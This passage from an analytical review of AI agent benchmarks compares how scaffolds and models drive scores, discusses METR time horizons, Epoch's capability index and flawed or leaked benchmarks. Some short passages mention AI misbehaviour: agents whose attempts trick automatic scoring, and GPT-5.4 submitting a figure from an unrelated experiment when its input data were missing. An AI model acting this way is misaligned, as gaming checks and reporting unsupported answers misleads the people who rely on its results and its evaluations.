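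Squaring and averaging each kind of effect gives a variance of 16.7 for the scaffolds, 0.6 for the models and 1.8 for the interaction. The scaffolds account for about 88% of the variation in the grid, the models for 3% and the interaction for 9%.

Zhang and colleagues report different figures, 18.48 for scaffolds and 2.37 for models, a ratio of 7.8. They calculated the variance across scaffolds for each model and averaged the results, then did the same across models for each scaffold. Both averages include the interaction, so each is 1.8 higher than the corresponding figure above. Without the interaction, the ratio would be about 30.

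### What the ratio depends on

The variance between models was small partly because Zhang and colleagues picked three that were nearly tied on a public coding leaderboard, with scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6. If the third model had scored 20 points lower than Kimi K2.6 in every scaffold, the scaffold variance and the interaction would be the same, but the model variance would rise from 0.6 to 102, about six times the scaffold variance. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to comparable models and don't present 7.8 as a general figure.

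The large variance between scaffolds was also partly a result of the study's design, because the minimal scaffold was deliberately bare. Few developers would release a coding agent that never retries a failed tool call. With only the improved and full scaffolds included, the scaffold variance falls from 16.7 to 6.7, and the ratio calculated by the paper's method falls from 7.8 to about 3.3.

The gaps between models are also small compared with the sampling error. If two models get different results on 20 of the 100 tasks, the standard error of the gap between them is about 4.5 points. The largest gaps between models within the three scaffolds were 3, 2.5 and 5 points, respectively. The two runs agreed to within a point for every combination of model and scaffold, but both used the same 100 tasks, so their agreement doesn't show how the models would compare on different tasks.

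The same problem weakens the claim about rankings. Zhang and colleagues count six cases, out of nine possible, in which two models swapped places when the scaffold changed. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200.

The effect of the scaffold looks more solid. In both runs, all three models improved at each step from the minimal to the improved to the full scaffold, gaining between 8.5 and 13 points in total. The full scaffold used about a quarter fewer tokens than the minimal one, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. The full scaffold still cost about 10% more, partly because the companies charge different prices for different kinds of token.

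The run records suggest how the gains arose. In the minimal scaffold, agents often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke other tests while fixing the first one. The full scaffold's checks caught edits that had not been applied and test commands that had run no tests. Agents in the improved scaffold sometimes mistook these failures for progress.

### Large effects on research questions

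Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. The second gave one model three roles, with a planner to split up the task, an actor to carry out the parts and a rater to review progress. In the third, the model wrote a plan without using tools, and a fresh call then carried it out. Each agent had three attempts at each of 139 questions, and Starace preregistered the predictions and analysis.

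The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst scaffold for each model. A fault in Anthropic's service crashed some of the Claude models' attempts, so the last two columns give results on the harder questions with those attempts left out and with them counted as failures.

| Model | Easier questions, crashes left out | Harder questions, crashes left out | Harder questions, crashes counted as failures |
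|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points | 20 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points | 10 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points | 14 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 points | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points | 6 points |

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The three Claude models fit this prediction on the easier questions. On the harder ones, excluding crashes, the strongest of the three had the largest gap between scaffolds, scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

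The difference between 26 and 28 points is too small to show that dependence on the scaffold grows with ability, and Haiku has the larger gap when crashes count as failures. The results do show that this dependence need not disappear in more capable models. The size of Opus's gap is less certain. Leaving out the crashes is fair if they occurred at random, but they involved fetching web pages and mostly affected the second and third scaffolds. If they were more common on questions that needed many pages, leaving them out makes those scaffolds look better than they are.

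The tools differed too. The ReAct agent controlled a web browser and had no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and an editor. Opus did about equally well in those two, so its large gap appeared only where the tools changed, and planning or review may explain little of it. Starace acknowledges this problem and treats the comparison between the second and third scaffolds as the clean test of structure. All five models also ran with extended reasoning turned off, which probably made a planning stage more useful than it would normally be.

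The smallest gaps in the table may be mostly chance. Each gap is the best of three scores minus the worst, so it can never be negative, and random variation would produce a gap of a few points even if the three scaffolds were identical.

Small tests exaggerate this problem. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points on simulated customer-service tasks, but that difference was four tasks out of 15, each attempted once.

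### CORE-Bench and the importance of the pairing

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce results from scientific papers, given their code and data. Its developers built a scaffold called CORE-Agent to compare models under equal conditions, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in it. When Nicholas Carlini ran the same model in Claude Code, it scored 78%, which rose to 95% after the developers corrected grading errors and removed an impossible task. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Sonnet 4.5 also did better in Claude Code, scoring 62% rather than 44%, but that the older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher in CORE-Agent.

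The developers were unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and held back stronger ones. The result undermined their plan to use the same scaffold for every model, because that comparison is fair only if the scaffold suits all the models about equally.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a corrected, 39-task version of the benchmark. The first column of results is for the model developer's own scaffold, which is Claude Code for the Opus models and Codex for GPT-5.4. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent.

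| Model | Developer's scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 84.6% | 51.3% |

CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4. If we split the variance in these nine scores the same way as in Zhang and colleagues' grid, the interaction between model and scaffold accounts for about 59%, and models and scaffolds on their own account for about 20% each. These shares are rough because one cell, GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent, produces most of the interaction, each score comes from one run of 39 tasks, and the reasoning settings varied.

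The gap between Opus 4.5's scores in Claude Code and CORE-Agent, originally 36 points, shrank here to less than 8 points, or three tasks. Part of the original gap may therefore have come from faulty tasks and grading rather than from the scaffold.

In one task, a fault in the scaffold caused one model to fail but not another. The agent had to run a program that trains a classifier and report the classifier's accuracy. In the CORE-Agent scaffold, the links to the data pointed to the wrong folder. Opus 4.6 deleted the broken links, made new ones and got the right answer. GPT-5.4 found the input folder empty, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a figure from a different experiment. In the Codex scaffold, GPT-5.4 found the data, fixed an unrelated crash and passed.

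Nadgir and colleagues also calculated the score an oracle would get by choosing the best of the three scaffolds for each task. It was 100% for both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. They also found that Opus 4.5 had the same overall score in OpenCode and CORE-Agent but different results on 12 of the 39 tasks. They conclude that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve.

Chance could produce both results. If Opus 4.5 failed at random on every task, at the rates in the table, there would be about an 88% chance that it solved every task in at least one of the three scaffolds, and its results in OpenCode and CORE-Agent would differ on 11 or 12 tasks. The oracle gets three attempts at each task, while an ordinary agent gets one. To show that the oracle benefits from different scaffolds rather than extra attempts, researchers would have to compare it with the best of three attempts in a single scaffold.

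The records of failed runs are better evidence. CORE-Agent accounted for 14 of the 18 failures in which the agent computed or reported the wrong quantity, and OpenCode accounted for all six failures to install required software. The scaffold also changed how the same model worked. GPT-5.4 got its answer by looking at an image of a chart in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs, but in 1% of its Codex runs. Agents that did this after giving up on the original code were right only about half the time.

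*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which analyses 30,859 runs from public leaderboards, also finds that changing the scaffold can alter which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score.

### Two scores for one model on one day

The choice of scaffold also affects how people read announcements of new models. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard scaffold and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter scaffold.

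The Standard scaffold is not tied to any company's model, and the foundation treats its score as the one for comparing models. The Provider Adapter scaffold used features that OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context. Its score therefore measures how well Astra plays with its developer's help, which is closer to the best performance anyone has gotten from it.

Both scores are valid, but if one model's score comes from the Provider Adapter scaffold and another's from the Standard one, any gain from the adapter would look like a difference between the models. The 37-point gap also doesn't show whether the features help models in general or suit Astra in particular. To find out, the foundation would need to run other companies' models with and without comparable features.

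### Small effects between working scaffolds

METR mostly measures time horizons with two scaffolds of its own, a plain ReAct loop and Triframe. In Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy before each step, several model calls propose actions, and others rate them. Sceptics suspected that METR was underestimating models by not using Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have refined for software work. In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5.

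METR found no significant difference in either case. It randomly resampled its results many times and recalculated the time horizons each time. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex came out ahead of Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in 14.5%. METR also gave Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, in case it had been running short, and the preliminary result barely changed.

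Some of the failures suggest that the commercial scaffolds were poorly suited to running without a user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its run by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed a plan to the end even after it became clear that the solution was poor. People mostly use these products interactively, so they can answer the agent's questions or correct its course.

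These results don't show that the scaffolds are equally good, because the experiments could have missed a modest gain. METR thinks that small changes to its versions of Claude Code and Codex might improve them moderately. OpenAI had also trained a separate model, GPT-5-Codex, which might have done better in Codex than GPT-5 did, though METR doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. In preliminary tests of METR's own scaffolds, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so the commercial scaffolds were compared with whichever of the two seemed to suit each model better.

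DeepSeek tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in eight scaffold configurations with the same parameters and tasks, and at the highest reasoning effort.

| Scaffold | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC (tools called through programs) | 67.6% | 85.8% |
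| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |

The two best configurations on both benchmarks were also the simplest, with a command line as the model's only tool. Four versions of Claude Code differed by less than 1.5 points, so updating one product mattered much less than switching products.

DeepSeek presents the table as evidence that the model's skills transfer well between scaffolds. That is reasonable, although DeepSeek had trained the model in several of them, and other models may be more sensitive to the choice of scaffold. But the model's DeepSWE scores vary by almost 9 points across scaffolds, which is more than the gaps between leading models. DeepSeek reports 74.0% for Claude Opus 5, 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 67.5% for Kimi K3. Its own model ranks first among these with the 74.2% it scored in mini-SWE, but would rank last with the 65.5% it scored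 in OpenCode.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (ICML 2026), Vats and Golev ran the models Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, pass rates in any two scaffolds differed by at most 8 percentage points (four tasks), and only the largest difference was statistically significant. However, the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

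Each scaffold also had its own typical way of failing. Agents in OpenCode, for instance, tended to sit idle until their time ran out. Both models showed the same patterns, so the scaffolds are the likely cause rather than a weakness in one model.

### Studies in which the model matters more

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, found nearly the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on scientific work in eight areas, such as simulating molecules and identifying unknown chemicals. They tested the models' reasoning ability separately with sets of questions and included it in a statistical model that predicted which tasks the agents would complete. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation this model explained, the type and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and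 the choice of scaffold for 1.5%.

Their three models were GPT-4o, from 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which differ much more in ability than the three that Zhang and colleagues chose. The two scaffolds, however, were similar: a ReAct loop and a loop in which the model requested tools in a structured format. Neither had the elaborate checks and recovery features of Zhang and colleagues' full scaffold, so the experiment did not test whether those features would help. This limits the support for its conclusion that better scaffolds alone cannot fix the agents' poor reasoning.

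The researchers also tried a stronger kind of help, giving agents part of the record of an earlier successful run before they started. In routine computational work, one or two steps from that record were enough to beat the usual result. In problems that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution. This is better evidence that the models themselves caused some of the failures, at least for the models of that period.

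Rodionov describes a broader study with a similar result. In IBM's Exgentic project, Bandel and colleagues tested five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks. Among the closed models, model choice explained more of the variation in scores than agent design did, though the design still noticeably affected any given model's scores.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement about percentages of variance comes from how researchers chose their models and scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues combined similar models with very different scaffolds, while Ríos-García and colleagues combined very different models with similar scaffolds. Neither percentage would carry over to a different set of agents. The points a model gains by moving from one named scaffold to another are easier to interpret, because that number doesn't change when someone adds a weaker model to the experiment.

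That gain still depends on the scaffold the model starts from. Two of the comparisons moved Opus 4.5 to Claude Code. It gained 36 points over CORE-Agent in the first CORE-Bench test, but showed no detectable gain over ReAct in METR's test. The tasks also differed, but the baselines probably explain much of the contrast. CORE-Agent had more detailed instructions and turned out not to suit Opus 4.5, while METR's ReAct loop did little more than let the model act and see the results.

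The other results mostly fit this explanation. Reasonably complete scaffolds that let the model run commands and read the output usually scored within 10 points of each other. Gaps of 20 points or more tended to occur when one scaffold lacked something or suited the model badly. Brilliantov and colleagues likewise found that direct access to the environment brought most of the gain and elaborate additions brought little.

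The explanation is easier to apply after an experiment than before it. Opus 4.6 solved every task with CORE-Agent, so anyone who tested the scaffold only with that model would have thought it excellent. Nothing in the scaffold's design showed that GPT-5.4 would fail nearly half of the same tasks. Evaluators therefore have to try more than one scaffold to estimate a new model's ability fairly.

Task length should also matter, because small improvements per step add up over long tasks. Starace's results suggest this, since with crashes left out, the gap between scaffolds was larger on the harder questions for all five models, though only slightly for Haiku and GPT-5.5. But length does not explain why Zhang and colleagues' results differ from METR's. Zhang and colleagues' scaffolds made a large difference even though people would need less than an hour for 91 of their 100 tasks, while METR's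 made no measurable difference on a set that includes much longer tasks. In these experiments, any effect of length was smaller than the effect of the baseline.

Finally, most of these studies compared pass rates under generous limits, which hides differences in cost. In Vats and Golev's experiment, two scaffolds could solve nearly the same number of tasks while one used many times more tokens. Starace found that ReAct agents averaged about 22 tool calls per attempt on the harder questions, compared with about 6 for agents that planned first and then carried out the plan. The cost of each correct answer ranged from $0.23, for Gemini with a planner and an executor, to $1.20, for Sonnet with a planner, an actor and a rater.

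Under a tight token budget, some of these differences in cost would become differences in pass rate, because the more wasteful agent would run out before it finished. But when METR quadrupled Claude Code's already generous allowance, it made almost no difference. The same two scaffolds can therefore look nearly equal in a study that allows millions of tokens per task and far apart in one that allows a few hundred thousand.

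## What public benchmark records show over time

Public benchmark records cover several years, while the crossed experiments compare agents at a single moment, so the records are the best evidence of how fast agents have improved. They are weaker evidence of why agents improved, because the models, the scaffolds and sometimes the tests changed over the same period.

### METR's time horizons

On its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes how it measures time horizons. For most tasks, it hires skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For each new model, METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, picks one and fixes faults unrelated to the model's ability. The agent then makes six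 attempts at every task in a separate test set, and reviewers look for attempts that tricked the scoring.

The first four values below come from the table METR published in January 2026 with its current task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. The last two are later measurements.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
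| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled about every 5.6 months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled every 3.7 months. METR (2026) fitted trends to many more models and got a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These rates correspond to growth of about 3.6, 7 and 17 times a year. Later estimates fall between the extremes. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

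The values also depend on the tasks and the curve fitting. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite and 3 hours 34 minutes on the enlarged one. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularisation, the part of the fitting that discourages extreme values, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If the correction took the full 20% off Claude Opus 4.5's horizon and nothing off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, the doubling time between them would lengthen from 3.7 months to 4.3.

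Doubling the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This probably made some of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet easier, but not the faster growth afterwards, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed the range where difficulty barely changes.

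### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the tasks would take people eight hours or more, and when METR released the suite, it had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest.

With so few long tasks, the shape of the fitted curve largely determines the result. If an agent passes 80% of four-hour tasks, METR's formula gives it a 50% horizon of 4 × 4^(1/k) hours, where k is the steepness of the curve. That is 12.7 hours if k is 1.2, 16 if k is 1 and 22.6 if k is 0.8. An evaluator needs results on many longer tasks to distinguish between these values.

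METR added the warning in May 2026, together with its result for Mythos Preview. In June it published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol but said they were not robust. Horizons from these months show that the agents could do long tasks, but they can't show whether growth was speeding up or slowing down.

In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker where the work required judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,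 its staff found none of the results useful.

This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer. But it also means the updated record measures something broader than the original, so a change in its slope could come from the new tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it allows examiners to compare students who took different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

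score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates these values together, which puts models on one scale even if nobody ran them on the same tests. Epoch can learn little about which model is better from a benchmark that every leading model nearly completes, so its estimates depend more on harder benchmarks as models improve. The disadvantage is that a model with very uneven skills still gets a single number.

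| Model | Release | Index | Points per year since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the best score over time, using data up to December 2025. The second line, starting in April 2024, was about 90% steeper than the first, rising roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024.

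Reasoning models are the obvious explanation, although OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, five months after the estimated change. The estimated date could be too early. If o1 brought a sudden jump as well as faster growth, two connected trend lines could fit the data best by meeting before the jump. The date is also uncertain because it is estimated from a small number of leading models.

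Even if the speed-up coincided exactly with the release of reasoning models, the timing could not separate their effect from that of the better tools and scaffolds released in the same period. The lack of a speed-up on WeirdML, a coding test without outside tools, is weak evidence that recent training methods were the cause. The index shows at most that something sped up progress during 2024.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* proposes a test of the reinforcement-learning explanation. If horizons grew unusually fast because developers were expanding RL from a very small base, growth should slow once RL takes up a sizable share of computing power, which the post expects in 2026 or 2027. Epoch's index showed no such slowdown by the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, slightly more than the 14 points a year on Epoch's,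 according to the Russian trade-press article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

### Unreleased models and the public trend

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests a larger change. Anthropic let METR examine unreleased models and internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's benchmark index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks had become about twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

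The estimate is higher partly because it includes unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI speeding up its own development), Zvi Mowshowitz explains that the public models alone could show a single step up at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. Adding the unreleased models makes the trend look steeper.

METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the change. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. Outsiders can't examine the evidence closely because in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found informative. The result also covers only one company, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the steadier growth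 of Epoch's index, which follows the best public model from any company.

### Newer models in the same scaffold

Guo and colleagues collected two series from SWE-bench Verified that hold the scaffold fixed, which METR's horizons and Epoch's index do not. Newer models raised the pass rate from 49.0% to 73.2% with a version of SWE-agent that uses dedicated tools, and from 52.8% to 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler scaffold. In both cases the gain was about 24 points, which roughly halved the number of failures.

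Changing the scaffold around one model can have an effect of similar size. *The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026), published on the research website Synopticon, collects 64 pairs of public results in which the same model ran on the same benchmark in two scaffolds. The median difference was 15.6 points, and the largest was 48, for o4-mini, which scored 6% in one scaffold and 54% in the other.

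| Benchmark | Median difference between two scaffolds |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (a small subset) | 31 points |
| GAIA (research questions) | 27 points |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 20 points |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing papers) | 16 points |
| ScienceAgentBench (scientific programming) | 12 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 10 points |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 8 points |

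On the full SWE-bench Verified, newer models raised scores by more than twice the typical difference between scaffolds. On the small subset, the difference between scaffolds was larger than the gain from newer models on the full set. The subset's results often come from one scaffold made for coding and one general-purpose scaffold, so they mostly show how much a poorly suited scaffold lowers scores.

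Donahue's numbers probably overstate the usual effect. For the SWE-bench leaderboards, he compared each model's highest-scoring system with its lowest. Each result is also a single snapshot, so chance probably inflates the differences, as it may have in Starace's comparison.

He also argues that better models need scaffolds at least as much as weaker ones, because the differences were slightly larger for more capable models and for newer ones. The differences grew by about 8 points from the weakest model he matched to the strongest, but he combined benchmarks with very different scaffolds, and the trend could come from which models people tested on which benchmark. His claim that Claude Code beat CORE-Agent for every Claude generation tested leaves out Opus 4.1, which did better in CORE-Agent.

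### Price and performance on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Many of Donahue's pairs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), where Princeton researchers record accuracy and cost. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used HAL to test whether models or scaffolds explain more of the variation in what users get for their money. Their data cover 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek on tasks such as coding, web research and scientific programming. On most benchmarks, models ran in both a specialist scaffold and HAL's generalist scaffold, in which a model acts by writing Python code.

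They first converted each score p, the share of tasks passed, into its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so moving from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as moving from 50% to 51%. Then they fitted a baseline regression:

logit(score) = constant + β × log(price) + benchmark effect

The benchmark effect accounts for some benchmarks being harder than others, and the price term accounts for the tendency of more expensive runs to score higher. This baseline had an adjusted R² of 0.519, which means that price and benchmark explained about half of the variation after a correction for the number of terms. Gundlach and colleagues then tried adding a separate effect for each model or for each scaffold. Adding scaffolds raised R² more than adding models did. When they added both, the order made little difference.

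Part of the reason is that the regression controls for price. More capable models usually cost more, so the price term, rather than the model effects, accounts for some of their advantage. The regression also compares scaffolds with HAL's generalist scaffold, which was less accurate than most of the specialist ones. The choice of scaffold would presumably explain less against a stronger general-purpose baseline.

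The regression could also fit scaffolds more flexibly than models. Each model got one effect across all benchmarks, so the regression could not represent a model that was good at coding but poor at using websites. Most specialist scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so their effects could match that benchmark closely. Adjusted R² corrects for the number of effects but not for this difference. Running a scaffold on only one benchmark also makes it hard to tell whether a good result comes from the scaffold's general design or from its fit to that benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues had few general scaffolds to compare. They also had Claude Opus carry out and review the data analysis under their guidance, though they published the code.

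Their most striking result is that a specialist scaffold sometimes reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They note that the price of a given level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so the best change of scaffold would be worth two years of progress. These cases, some of them on CORE-Bench Hard, compare the cheapest result from each scaffold at a given accuracy, and the two results may come from different models. A user who keeps the same model might save much less.

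The results for individual models were mixed. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialist scaffold made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, changing the scaffold helped some models and hurt others. On most benchmarks, changing the scaffold also changed the models' ranking. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a leaderboard should test models with the scaffold people will use or, to measure maximum ability, try several and report the best result.

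Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that some post-training enhancements, a category that included scaffolds, improved performance as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in pre-training compute would have. The gain from the tree-search method LATS was equivalent to about a tenfold increase. Scaffolds therefore mattered well before the current agents, but these estimates describe early models.

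### Estimates of training compute

To separate bigger training runs from better methods, outsiders need a record of training compute alongside the benchmark scores. Epoch AI estimates it in two main ways. The first counts the arithmetic in the training:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the active ones count. The second method starts from the hardware:

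compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × training time

For a hypothetical model with a trillion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the first formula gives 9 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company trained it for 90 days on 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that peak, the second formula gives about 9.3 × 10²⁵. When both sets of figures are available, each estimate can be used to check the other.

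OpenAI did not publish the figures for either calculation for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so Epoch relied on indirect evidence. In 2025 it judged that OpenAI had chosen to put more computing power into post-training a model smaller than GPT-4.5. Because post-training had previously used so little computing power, the smaller model's total could still be lower than GPT-4.5's. This plausibly explains which model used more computing power, but it doesn't give a precise ratio between them.

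No comparable estimate seems to be public for the closed models of 2026. Their developers rarely disclose the number of parameters, the amount of data, or how many chips they used and for how long. Reinforcement learning makes the total computation harder to estimate, because it depends on how many attempts the model made during training and how long they were. Infobae reports that METR, which saw Anthropic's compute data, was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the company's speed-up. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in development, with great uncertainty, but readers of the redacted report can't reproduce that calculation.

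### Saturated, flawed and leaked benchmarks

Even a complete series of scores can mislead if the benchmark stops working properly. The clearest example is SWE-bench Verified, which supplied both fixed-scaffold series. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted to retire it. In September, Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

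OpenAI's auditors examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. An agent that fixed every bug correctly could therefore still fail many of them. The best score in the two fixed-scaffold series, 76.8%, leaves 116 problems unsolved, and a good share of those could have faulty tests. As agents approach the ceiling these tests impose, their scores rise slowly even if their skill is still improving quickly.

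The auditors also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This has the opposite effect on the trend, because published solutions have had more time to enter newer models' training data. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and the answer may vary by model. Comparing scaffolds around one model is safer, because the model's prior exposure to the problems is the same in each.

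METR keeps its tasks private, which makes leaks less likely but prevents outsiders from checking the tasks for faults. The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

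OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates from its own staff's data that, between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. For a rough comparison with METR's results, fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. The October figure is far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Mythos Preview, but the increase implies a doubling time of about five months, not much slower than METR's trend.

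The same fit puts the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, almost no growth. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* likewise found that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart. He concludes that such charts badly mislead people about real work. But my 80% figures lie well outside the range of OpenAI's data, and OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks became harder, the agents improved more than either calculation suggests.

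## What developers report about how their agents were built

Developers know which parts of an agent they changed, how much computing power they used and which experiments failed, so their accounts could answer much of what public scores leave unclear. How much they disclose depends largely on whether they release the model's weights. Companies that do often publish a technical report with the model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish launch pages and system cards, which mostly cover test results and risks.

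### DeepSeek's recipe for V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash for long agent runs and used it in its experiments on reasoning effort and teams of agents. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a small part of its parameters on each token. The main network has 552 billion parameters, and a separate lookup memory has 196 billion. The model activates 16 billion parameters per token when generating output and 8 billion when processing input.

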